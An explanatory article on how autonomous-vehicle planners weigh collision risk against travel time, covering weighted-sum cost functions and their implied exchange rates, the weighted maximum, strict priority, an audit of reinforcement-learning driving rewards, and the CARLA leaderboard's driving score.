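# Safety and travel time in autonomous vehicle planning: can collision risk and trip duration share one utility?

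## The choice a driving planner makes between risk and time

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software instead of a human. The software uses cameras and other sensors to estimate where the surrounding traffic is and where it will go next, then decides how the car should move. The planner is the part of the software that makes this last decision. It produces a trajectory, which is the car's path over the next few seconds and its speed at each point along that path.

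A planner can usually shorten a trip by accepting a slightly higher risk of collision. Many planners decide how much more risk to accept by adding risk and time into a single score. This practice conflicts with the claim that safety and travel time cannot share one utility, which is a single number for how good an option is. The claim can be read in several ways, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the software computes.

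### What a planner computes

*Safe Temporal Planning for Urban Driving*, by Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, describes the four layers into which autonomous driving is usually divided. Route planning picks the roads. A behaviour layer picks the next manoeuvre, such as cruising on a highway or stopping at a stop sign. Motion planning turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, and a low-level controller works the throttle and steering so that the car follows it. The trade-off between risk and time happens mostly in the two middle layers, and "planner" can refer to both. Planning runs about ten times a second, so the car drives only the start of each trajectory before a new one replaces it. A ten-minute trip therefore involves some 6,000 separate choices.

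For each choice, the planner in *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) takes in the car's present state, a reference path to follow, and the predicted positions of all other road users, with a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. It outputs a list of the car's future states at fixed intervals.

Many trajectories would be acceptable, so the planner scores each candidate with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. The cost function in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) has one part that depends only on where and when the trajectory starts and ends, and another that accumulates along the way. A planner can instead maximise a utility, which is essentially a cost with the sign reversed. *Task-Motion Planning for Safe and Efficient Urban Driving* (2020) does this with one utility function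 that accounts for both the cost and the safety of each action.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner whose steps are easy to follow. The software samples a large number of trajectories and works out, for each, the risk to every road user nearby. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and keeps those in the highest level that has any. It scores these with a cost function, executes the cheapest, and starts again. In normal driving the total cost is a sum:

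J_total = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility

Comfort covers acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Mobility is the aim of arriving as early as possible, which Geisslinger and colleagues describe as "often in direct contrast to safety", since safety favours lower speeds. When the three terms are added together, a fall in one can offset a rise in another. Engineers set the parameters that determine how large a rise can be offset.

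### Risk as probability times severity

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a bad event, its cause or its probability. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, uses the definition from formal risk analysis, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. In his example, a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries a risk of one expected death.

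A planner needs to account for both the probability and the severity of a collision. If it used only probability, it would treat tapping a bumper at walking pace the same as an equally likely collision with a pedestrian at 40 mph. Using only severity would prevent the car from ever passing an oncoming lorry, because a head-on crash is always possible.

Severity is the harder factor to quantify. Geisslinger and colleagues use a scale of harm from 0 to 1. They compute how much a collision would change each party's velocity from the masses, speeds and angle of impact, then convert this change into a probability of serious injury using a curve they fitted to American crash records. They do not count property damage, age or gender. Because a car is so much heavier than a pedestrian, a collision changes the pedestrian's velocity by nearly the full speed of the car. A trajectory's risk to a person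 is the highest value of collision probability times harm along it. More recent work refines this idea. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) derives risk from the uncertainty in another vehicle's position, heading and speed, quickly enough for a planner to use while driving, and *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also defines risk as expected collision severity.

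Multiplying probability by harm gives the same risk for a 10% chance of harm 0.001 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm 1, although only the second could plausibly kill someone. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore add a separate term for the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability. Goodall would let the value placed on a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Neither correction matters much when both options carry a tiny chance of the same outcome, as they do in most routine driving decisions.

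### The conflict in ordinary driving

Public discussion of self-driving ethics has often focused on versions of the trolley problem in which a car that cannot brake in time must hit either a child or a wall. Goodall objects that such cases assume two options and certain outcomes, and that most drivers will never face one. He points instead to where a car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows the vehicle in front, all of which carry some risk of a crash. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues in The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* that above walking pace no car is certain to stop for a child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is too slow to be useful.

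Suppose an automated car on a street lined with parked cars takes half a second to begin braking and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph, but less than 4 from 10 mph. If a child steps out 6 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 mph stops more than 2 metres short of her, while one travelling at 17 mph hits her at nearly 12 mph. Driving at the lower speed adds about nine seconds over 100 metres of parked cars. On almost every pass no child steps out, so the car takes longer without avoiding a collision.

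Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, when a nine-year-old came out from between stopped cars. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

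According to Waymo's own statement, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had braked to below 6 mph when it hit the child. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" before then, given how near it was to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The car had been travelling at 17 mph, well under the posted limit of 25 mph, so the limit did not determine how fast it should pass a line of stopped vehicles. Driving more slowly would have added a few seconds to the trip, when nobody could know whether those seconds would matter.

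At a left turn across oncoming traffic, the price of safety is waiting. Say the turn takes 5 seconds. A 6-second gap leaves one second to spare if an oncoming driver is going faster than the software estimated, or if a pedestrian steps into the side street and halts the turn halfway. An 8-second gap leaves three. If oncoming cars arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the expected wait for a gap of at least T seconds is

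(e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ

With ten cars a minute (again an assumed figure), this gives a wait of about 4 seconds for a 6-second gap, 9 seconds for an 8-second gap and 16 seconds for a 10-second gap. Each extra second of margin adds more waiting than the one before.

Slower driving is not always safer, however. Goodall notes that a car that stops on a fast road is often in danger. Some delay also adds no safety. Planners commonly guarantee that a car can always stop by ending every planned trajectory at a standstill, which lowers the average speed. The planner developed by Cserna and colleagues first looks for a fast trajectory, then searches for a safe way to stop from points along it. In simplified simulations over 100 metres, it reached a higher average speed with the same guarantee. A developer who switches to this planner saves time and, by that measure, gives up no safety. Risk and time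 conflict only among efficient options, where improving one means worsening the other.

### A running example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a planner can drive the same trip slowly or fast. The slow drive takes 600 seconds and has a fatal-collision probability of 2 in 100 million. The fast drive takes 540 seconds and has a probability of 3 in 100 million. Each fatal collision kills exactly one person. These probabilities are at least of the right order of magnitude. In Britain, a car journey of roughly 370 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a five-mile trip carries a chance of between 1 and 2 in 100 million.

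The fast trip saves 60 seconds and adds 1 in 100 million to the probability of a death. Dividing the one by the other gives

60 s ÷ 0.00000001 = 6,000,000,000 s per expected death,

or about 190 years of travel time.

The fast setting saves a minute per trip, which adds up to 190 years over 100 million trips. Over those trips, it leads to three expected deaths, compared with two for the slow setting. The calculation should cover a whole fleet because the same software drives every car in it. As Goodall observes, any imbalance in crash risk that developers encode will turn up as actual crashes.

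The fast trip saves 190 years of travel time for each additional expected death. Choosing between the trips also requires a trade-off rate, the amount of saved travel time that would exactly compensate for a given increase in risk. Someone who thinks 100 years of saved time makes up for one expected death should choose the fast trip, and someone who would want 300 years should choose the slow one.

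The example leaves out nonfatal injuries. It also doesn't account for the fact that passengers save the time while people outside the car bear part of the added risk. Goodall discusses a patent in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car. This may lower the total risk, but it transfers some of the remaining risk to the people in the small car, who never agreed to it.

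### Hard constraints and soft objectives

In the sum used by Geisslinger and colleagues, risk is a soft objective. The planner reduces it where it can but may accept more risk in exchange for comfort or time. A hard constraint, by contrast, is a condition that an option must meet before the planner considers it, however good it is otherwise. The planner in *RACP* (2024) has both. The worst risk anywhere along the trajectory must stay below a threshold, and within that limit the planner minimises its other costs.

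In the running example, a limit of 2.5 in 100 million excludes the fast trip, and would exclude it even if it saved nine minutes. A limit of 4 in 100 million admits both trips, and the planner then picks the fast one if time is the only remaining objective. The choice of trip therefore depends on the limit, which someone had to set.

Constraints on risk are also rarely absolute, because a car in traffic has to follow some trajectory even when none is safe enough. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk, so their car won't overtake a cyclist if doing so would exceed the limit and it can stay behind. The planner trades risk against time when choosing among trajectories that meet the limit, but if none does, it drops every term except risk from its cost function and takes a trajectory that exceeds the limit.

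### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that safety and time cannot be combined in one utility can mean that the two have no common unit, that there is no precise exchange rate between them, or that no amount of time saved outweighs even the smallest loss of safety. People arguing about planners often switch between these meanings.

The lack of a common unit does not by itself prevent a planner from weighing risk against time. Travel time is measured in seconds and risk in expected deaths, but drivers easily weigh time against petrol, which is measured in litres. A weighted comparison needs what Goodall calls "directly comparable values", and engineers can construct those. He reproduces an example from a Google patent that assigns a penalty of 1 to both a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 10% chance of losing a useful camera view. He notes that the magnitudes are only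 examples, but they show that different kinds of quantities can be converted to one scale and added. An objector has to show that the conversion is illegitimate, which takes an argument about what such numbers measure. A developer persuaded by that argument would keep risk and time as separate figures and look for a way of choosing that never adds them.

Someone who denies that there is a precise rate can still agree that saving an hour is worth a one-in-a-trillion chance of death and that saving a second is not worth a one-in-a-thousand chance. In between, perhaps nothing makes 190 years per expected death the right rate rather than 150 or 250. The two trips might then be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The argument for this view is about the structure of preferences, and people can accept it without ranking safety first. The view suggests a planner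 that uses a range of rates. Such a planner would discard any option that loses at every rate in the range and would need another rule to choose among the rest.

The claim that no amount of time outweighs any safety is much stronger. Anyone who holds it must choose the slow trip even if the fast one takes ten seconds and adds only one in a trillion to the risk. Under this rule, called a lexicographic order or strict priority, time counts only between equally safe options. Strict priority does not depend on a difference in units, since a planner could also give preventing pedestrians' deaths strict priority over preventing passengers' deaths. It also does not follow from the lack of a precise rate between safety and time, because strict priority makes the slow trip better, while incomparability means that neither trip is better.

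Giving safety strict priority over travel time requires a moral argument that no amount of convenience can outweigh safety, and it leads to a planner that ranks its objectives rather than summing them. It must also account for the risk that every trip carries. As Geisslinger and colleagues point out, a vehicle that accepts no risk does not move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

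## How a weighted sum sets an exchange rate between collisions and minutes

When a planner adds risk and time into one score, the weights in that score determine how much saved time makes up for a given risk, whether or not the engineers who chose them ever worked out the figure. The simplest score of this kind is

J = a × p + b × t

where p is the probability of a collision, t is the travel time in seconds, and a and b are fixed weights. The planner picks the option with the lowest J.

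### From two weights to a rate

Suppose a faster trip raises the collision probability by Δp and saves Δt seconds. The added risk raises the score by a × Δp, and the saved time lowers it by b × Δt. The two trips score the same when these amounts are equal, which happens when

Δt / Δp = a / b

If a is the weight on expected collisions and b is the weight on travel time in seconds, the ratio a/b is the trade-off rate, in seconds per collision. The planner takes the faster trip if it saves more than a/b seconds for each expected collision it adds, and otherwise takes the slower one.

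Only the ratio of the two weights affects how options rank, because doubling both weights doubles every option's score and leaves their order unchanged. Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-Based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multiobjective Robot Planning Problems*, show this for any number of objectives, and so rescale all weights to add up to 1. A large weight on collisions therefore shows a strong preference for safety only if it is large relative to the weight on time. For example, a weight of 1,000,000 per collision and 1 per second values avoiding a collision at a million seconds, or less than twelve days.

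The running example set 600 seconds at a risk of 2 in 100 million against 540 seconds at 3 in 100 million. The fast trip scores lower when a × 0.00000001 is less than b × 60, which means when a/b is below the 6 billion seconds, or 190 years, that it saves per expected death. With b set to 1, the scores are:

| Collision weight a | Slow trip | Fast trip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600.02 | 540.03 | fast |
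| 3 billion | 660 | 630 | fast |
| 6 billion | 720 | 720 | tie |
| 9 billion | 780 | 810 | slow |

If an engineer raised the collision weight from 1 million to 1 billion, the car would still take the fast trip. Botros and colleagues found that weights had a similarly uneven effect when they planned curves that traded path length against jerk. Evenly spaced weights produced many nearly identical trajectories and left a large gap with no trajectories.

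### Why real cost functions obscure the rate

Most planners use a more complicated cost than this. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) adds up penalties for straying from a reference path, departing from a reference speed, steering, accelerating, and risk. The risk penalty is a weight times the estimated collision probability, plus a very large fixed penalty if that probability exceeds 5%. The hand-tuned starting weights are 100 for collision probability and 2.2 for speed.

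The cost uses a speed penalty in place of travel time, so dividing 100 by 2.2, which gives about 45, doesn't produce a number of seconds. The conversion to seconds depends on how fast the car is going. Suppose the penalty were the square of the gap between actual and reference speed, with a reference of 10 metres per second. Slowing from 10 to 9 would add 1 to the penalty and slowing from 5 to 4 would add 11, although the car loses one metre of progress each second in both cases. The planner would therefore accept eleven times as much risk to avoid the second slowdown.

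The collision probability in the cost function is also a forecast, based on a model of where other vehicles might go. Because the car replans ten times a second, it avoids most of the collisions the model predicts. If one predicted collision in a thousand happened, a rate of one hour per predicted collision would amount to a thousand hours per real one. Working out the rate from the weights therefore requires knowing how well the predictions match crashes on the road.

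Many planners don't estimate the probability of a collision and instead use a proxy such as distance to obstacles. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions used to train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which the software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. They advise designers to score outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. Some of the reward functions they reviewed rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalised it for changing lanes, and a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. A proxy can also omit part of the risk. If the safety penalty depends only on the gap to the parked cars, it is the same at 17 mph as at 10 mph, despite the longer stopping distance. The planner then counts the time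 saved by driving faster but not the added risk.

Other cost functions count the same harm twice. Add a third term, c × r, to the simple score, where r is some other measure of danger that rises along with the collision probability p. The trade-off rate becomes

(a + c × dr/dp) / b

where dr/dp is how much r rises for a small rise in p. An engineer who reads only a and b will underestimate the rate. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a designer penalises both collisions and repair costs, so damage to the car counts under both headings. Deleting one penalty would not fix this, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers wear. The designer would have to separate out the shared part and count it once.

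*BAP-SRL* (2026), which trains a planner for intersections with mixed traffic, has an overlap of this kind. Its reward includes a penalty for each collision and a separate penalty for risk, which rises non-linearly as the time to collision approaches zero. The risk penalty lets the planner learn from danger before an impact, but it also makes dr/dp, and therefore the trade-off rate, vary between situations. The 5% threshold used by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues changes the rate more abruptly. With their starting weights, a rise in collision probability from 3% to 4% adds 1 to the cost, while a rise from 4.5% to 5.5% adds 1 plus the very large penalty. Geisslinger and colleagues count only a person's highest risk along a trajectory, so a second equally dangerous moment adds nothing.

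The trade-off also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If a planner with a five-second horizon speeds up now and creates a conflict eight seconds later, it counts the saved time immediately but counts the conflict only when a later plan reaches that far. By then, braking may be harder.

Discounting has a similar effect over longer periods. A learning algorithm that uses discounting multiplies each future reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every time step until the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision 30 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full penalty. A delay 30 seconds away shrinks by the same proportion, so the rate between harm and delay at the same moment stays the same. But the rate between a collision 30 seconds away and a second saved now falls to a twentieth of a/b. Knox and colleagues note that nearly all the driving papers they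 examined discounted future rewards to help the software learn, although a task with a definite end, such as a trip, generally calls for no discounting.

*Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) gives each term a separate weight at each step of the plan and requires that no weight increase from one step to the next. The same collision can therefore carry a lower penalty at the end of the plan than at the start, but never a higher one.

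### Efficient options that no weights select

Even with an accurate measure of risk and no hidden terms, a weighted sum can never select some efficient options. Suppose a car behind a cyclist can wait, pull out slowly with a wide gap, or overtake at once. On arbitrary scales of risk and delay, these options score (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). The slow overtake is efficient, because waiting takes longer and overtaking at once is riskier. With weight a on risk and b on time, the costs are:

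- waiting: 10b
- slow overtake: 6a + 6b
- overtaking at once: 10a

The slow overtake beats waiting only if 6a + 6b is less than 10b, which means a/b is below 2/3. It beats overtaking at once only if 6a + 6b is less than 10a, which means a/b is above 3/2. No ratio meets both conditions. The car waits if a/b is above 1 and overtakes at once if it is below 1. If a/b is 1, waiting and overtaking at once both have a weighted sum of 10a, while the slow overtake has 12a.

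On a graph with risk along one axis and time along the other, all options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards zero until it touches the last available option. Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, use this geometry to show that a weighted sum finds only the efficient options on the outer boundary of the set, known as its convex hull. The line joining (0, 10) to (10, 0) passes through (5, 5), so (6, 6) lies behind it. Had the slow overtake scored (4, 4), equal weights would have selected it. (A fleet that waited half the time and overtook at once the other half would average (5, 5), which beats the slow overtake on both counts.)

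Gaps like this arise easily in planning, because when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, or go between two obstacles, there may be no smooth progression from one kind of path to the next. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) give the example of a robot that must balance the length of its path against its distance from two static obstacles. Many of the efficient paths pass between the obstacles at various distances. The weighted sum finds only a small subset of the efficient paths, and adjusting the weights more finely doesn't recover the others.

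### The weighted maximum

Wilde and colleagues propose scoring each option by its largest weighted objective instead of the sum. For risk and time, the cost becomes

J_max = max(a × risk, b × time)

With equal weights of 1, the weighted maximum is 10 for waiting, 6 for the slow overtake and 10 for overtaking at once, so the planner picks the slow overtake. It makes the same choice for any a/b between 3/5 and 5/3. With suitable weights, the weighted maximum can select any efficient option. Because it depends only on the largest term, it gives (6, 6) and (6, 2) the same value at equal weights. Wilde and colleagues break such ties by adding a very small multiple of the ordinary sum.

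The comparison between the weighted sum and the weighted maximum used 200 random sets of weights for each planning problem. The first measure was the number of distinct efficient trajectories each method found. The second was the largest gap, meaning the greatest distance from any efficient option to the nearest one found. The third was coverage, the share of possible scores that at least one found trajectory beats. Each cell in the table gives the result for the weighted sum, then the weighted maximum.

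| Problem | Distinct trajectories | Largest gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 9, 17 | 0.49, 0.15 | 0.49, 0.65 |
| Car on a three-lane road | 22, 29 | 0.52, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Network of paths, total closeness to obstacles | 11, 40 | 0.26, 0.19 | 0.71, 0.75 |
| Network of paths, closest approach to an obstacle | 6, 10 | 0.42, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.80 |

In the driving problem, an automated car shares the road with a human-driven car, and the planner balances the automated car's heading, lane position, speed and distance from the other car. The weighted maximum nearly halved the largest gap but barely changed coverage, because the weighted sum already found most of the range of trade-offs, though mainly as variations on a few types of trajectory. These simulations use distance as a proxy for risk, and they show how many options each method can reach, but not whether passengers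 or other road users would prefer the additional ones.

The weighted maximum is harder to compute than the weighted sum in some planners. Where trajectories vary continuously, the software can minimise one extra number while requiring every weighted objective to stay below it, which Wilde and colleagues consider no fundamentally harder than minimising a sum. Where the planner searches a network of possible paths, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their search of a 2,000-point network took, on average, up to about 35 times as long as an ordinary shortest-path search, though still under half a second. A faster approximate method from Kalavadia and colleagues cut the average time on the largest of their maps with three objectives from 84.5 seconds to 6.9, with a mean error of 2.7%, but even that is far too long for a planner that starts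 again every tenth of a second.

When a planner uses the weighted sum instead of the weighted maximum, with the same weights and n objectives, its choice scores at most n times as badly on the weighted maximum as the best option does. In the cyclist example, which has two objectives, the sum's choice scores 10 and the best option scores 6. The ratio is about 1.7, within the limit of 2.

The weighted maximum still gives each option a single number. Other formulas can also select the slow overtake. For example, squaring risk and delay before adding them gives it the lowest score, 72, against 100 for each alternative. Weighted sums miss some options, which is a reason to doubt straight addition but does not show that risk and time cannot share a utility.

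A weighted sum has the same exchange rate everywhere, whereas the rate in a weighted maximum depends on whether weighted risk or weighted time is larger. In the maximum, a small reduction in the smaller term has almost no effect, which can lead to bad choices. With equal weights, minimizing the weighted maximum selects a (risk, delay) pair of (9, 9) over (1, 10), accepting nine times the risk to reduce the delay by a tenth. Minimizing the weighted sum selects (1, 10), because its total is 11 and the total for (9, 9) is 18.

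Wilde and colleagues describe finding suitable weights as a remaining challenge, and *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) points out that each choice of weights yields only one option. The planner it proposes keeps every efficient trajectory it finds in a single search, so the choice among them can come later.

### Choosing and learning the weights

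Engineers have mostly set weights by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained their software, observed its driving and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Weights chosen this way may suit one algorithm in one test environment but produce different driving elsewhere. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) still describes balancing safety, efficiency and comfort in a cost function as a manual process of trial and error.

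The review suggests inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy, which infers the weights from recorded human driving. These recordings contain few crashes, which makes the collision weight hard to infer. At the probabilities in the running example, a million recorded trips would probably include no fatal collision. The algorithm would have to infer the collision weight from proxies for risk, such as the speeds and gaps that drivers chose. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) trains a planner to rank the positions the car could reach, using collision risk and off-road violations as well as expert behaviour. The resulting exchange rate depends on how the training combines these signals. *Directional Corrections* learns from people who indicate which way a plan should change. A person who asks for earlier braking gives direct evidence that the current rate is too low in that situation.

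An optimiser can also adjust the weights. *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Nonlinear MPC in Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) used one to tune a robot's planner and reduced average path length by 38.7% compared with hand-tuned weights. The optimiser looked for the weights that did best on a composite performance score, but whoever builds such a score still has to decide how much each part of it counts.

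*Multi-Objective Search*, a survey by Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues (2026), observes that using a weighted sum requires the decision maker to know already how much loss on one objective is acceptable for a gain on another. It describes an alternative in which software computes the efficient options and a person then picks one. This works for choosing a route before departure. But a planner that chooses a new trajectory ten times a second can't wait for a person each time, so a developer has to write the selection rule in advance.

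Some recent planners let the passenger adjust the weights. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained software in a driving simulator to respond to settings for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. The passenger cannot change the collision penalties, which belong to a separate core reward. This keeps a fixed but lets b vary, so a passenger who turns up the speed setting still lowers a/b. Average speed rose significantly with that setting. Their main comparison averages collision rates over all the settings, so it doesn't show whether the faster ones led to more crashes. The software was far from ready for real roads, as it completed only 57% of its routes on average and ignored traffic lights.

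Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let passengers ask in ordinary language for the car to drive differently. A language model turns a request such as "I am running late" into new weights, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and a new reference speed. It then describes the change without mentioning the weights and waits for the passenger to agree, so the passenger approves a new exchange rate without seeing it. In one case, it said the car would "still be cautious about safety, but the priority is to drive faster". When a passenger who was running late became very late, the model raised the speed weight from 7 to 9, lowered the collision weight from 6 to 5, and increased the reference speed from 15 to 20 metres per second. In a simulated merge, every request they tried led to a time between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds, because the surrounding traffic determined the car's speed. They did not report the collision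 risk for each request, so readers cannot tell how much the risk changed across that 0.4-second range.

They also gave the model written descriptions of a harder merge, in which another car would not make room. One description put safety ahead of progress, and another stated that the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. The ratio of collision weight to speed weight was nearly four times as high under the cautious description. When the car used the weights from the other description before it merged, it collided, even though the large penalty above 5% was still in the cost. When it used the cautious weights during the approach and the other weights after the merge, it gave way and then accelerated to match the traffic.

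## The rates found in published rewards, benchmark scores and learned driving

Engineers who tune weights by trial and error don't usually calculate the exchange rate they end up with. Knox and colleagues audited published driving software to find the rates it implies (2021, revised 2022). They collected 19 papers on driving by reinforcement learning, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied 10 in detail. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discounting, time steps and the events that end a drive, so they got the missing details by writing to the researchers. They analysed nine of the 10 reward functions and left out the other because a collision appeared to be impossible in its task. All 10 papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe an earlier generation of software.

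### From a reward to kilometres per collision

The audit compares three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. A reward function gives each of them a total score. Knox and colleagues then look for the mixture of successful trips and crashes that has the same average score as staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, this mixture satisfies

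score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

The crash frequency in that mixture is the indifference point. Software that crashes less often scores better by driving than by staying parked, and software that crashes more often scores worse. (The calculation assumes that some mixture always balances the safe option, which utility theory calls continuity.)

An invented reward gives 1 point for completing a 1 km trip, 0.5 for getting halfway, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking have the same expected score when p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9.5) = 0. This gives p = 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905, which means 9.5 completed trips for every crash. The car covers 9.5 km on the completed trips and 0.5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so the indifference point is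 10 km per collision.

When staying parked scores 0 and progress earns a fixed reward per kilometre, driving scores higher than parking only if the average distance between collisions exceeds the collision penalty divided by that reward. In this example the reward is 1 per kilometre, so a designer who wanted the car to stay parked unless it could average 100,000 km between collisions would need a penalty of 100,000.

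### What nine reward functions accepted

The table gives the scores that Knox and colleagues estimated for the nine reward functions. Each row has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
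| Town driving, rewarded for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, rewarded for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, rewarded for keeping clear of other cars | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, rewarded for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(The printed crash score for the crowd task is −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the audit's final result for that task.)

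In seven of the nine rows, a trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked. One of the seven is a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say readers should not judge by the standards of real roads. In most of the others, the reward for moving builds up so quickly that the collision penalty hardly matters. The roundabout software earned 5 points every tenth of a second at its best speed and lost 10 for a collision, so about two tenths of a second of driving offset a crash. The distance reward gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, which equals the reward for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

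Completing the trip scores highest in every row, so these scores don't mean that the software learned to seek out crashes. A crash ends the drive and forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. In the roundabout task, crashing scores 623.5 points less than finishing, and only 10 of those points come from the collision penalty. The rewards become a problem when the software can't drive safely at all. A human driver may decide not to set out in severe weather, but under these seven rewards, even a certain crash halfway would score higher than staying at home.

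The two remaining rewards do score staying parked higher than crashing. Their indifference points are 1.02 km per collision for the crowd and 0.11 km for the intersection. Knox and colleagues compared these with police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre. They multiplied that group's rate by 37 to estimate its crash rate when drunk. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than this, and the strictest allows crashes 2,000 times as often.

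The comparison is unfair to the software because police reports leave out many minor collisions, while a simulator can count every contact. But drunk teenagers would need about 2,000 unreported collisions for every reported one to close the gap. Knox and colleagues describe the human figures as very rough bounds on the risk that American society tolerates, since the law allows 16-year-olds to drive but not to drive drunk.

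The same two rewards also show how much time equals one collision. The intersection software lost 0.05 points per second and 10 points per collision, so a collision counted as much as 200 seconds. The crowd reward deducted 1 point per second and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points per collision, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. A collision therefore counted as much as 39 minutes at the software's average speed of about 1.35 metres per second, and about seven hours at 5 metres per second.

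Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. Untrained software crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is large, it may learn to stay still and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty low enough to keep a novice moving will be too low once the software drives well. They suggest setting the true penalty by the risk people would accept on real roads, then training with a smaller one that gradually rises to the true value, so that the software ends up optimising the true reward. A better starting policy could also help, because software that already drives fairly well can earn a positive score despite a heavy penalty. Knox and colleagues don't test either remedy on a driving task and leave a demonstration to future work.

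Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers also used rewards that mixed outcomes with hints about how to drive, such as points for overtaking. Eight of those 13 were among the 10 papers they studied closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the hints from the outcomes the designers wanted. Without that separation, it is unclear how much of the reward that offsets a collision represents something passengers value.

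The audit is strong evidence against these numbers and against adjusting them until the software seems to drive well. It is much weaker evidence against combining safety and time in one utility. Under the same formula for the invented reward, a collision every 10 km is acceptable if the penalty is 10, and one every 100,000 km if the penalty is 100,000. Knox and colleagues themselves propose keeping a single utility and expressing every outcome in money.

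### The CARLA driving score

Researchers also need a score to compare finished driving systems, and many of these scores combine collisions with progress. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator whose developers run a public leaderboard. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score for a route is

driving score = route completion × 1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers, n is the number of infractions of a given type, and c is the coefficient for that type. The sum runs over all types, and the final result is the average over all routes. The table shows how a single infraction changes an otherwise perfect score of 100.

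| Infraction | Coefficient | Driving score | Equivalent loss of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50.0 | 50.0% |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 | 41.2% |
| Hitting a static object | 0.60 | 62.5 | 37.5% |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 | 28.6% |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 | 20.0% |

A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route gets the same score as one that drives perfectly and stops halfway. The collision therefore lowers the score as much as missing 500 metres of a 1 km route, or 5 km of a 10 km route. Each further collision takes off fewer points, with 16.7 for the second pedestrian and 8.3 for the third. A car that hits ten pedestrians and finishes still scores 9.1, while a car that never moves scores 0, so this score has no indifference point between finishing with collisions and never moving.

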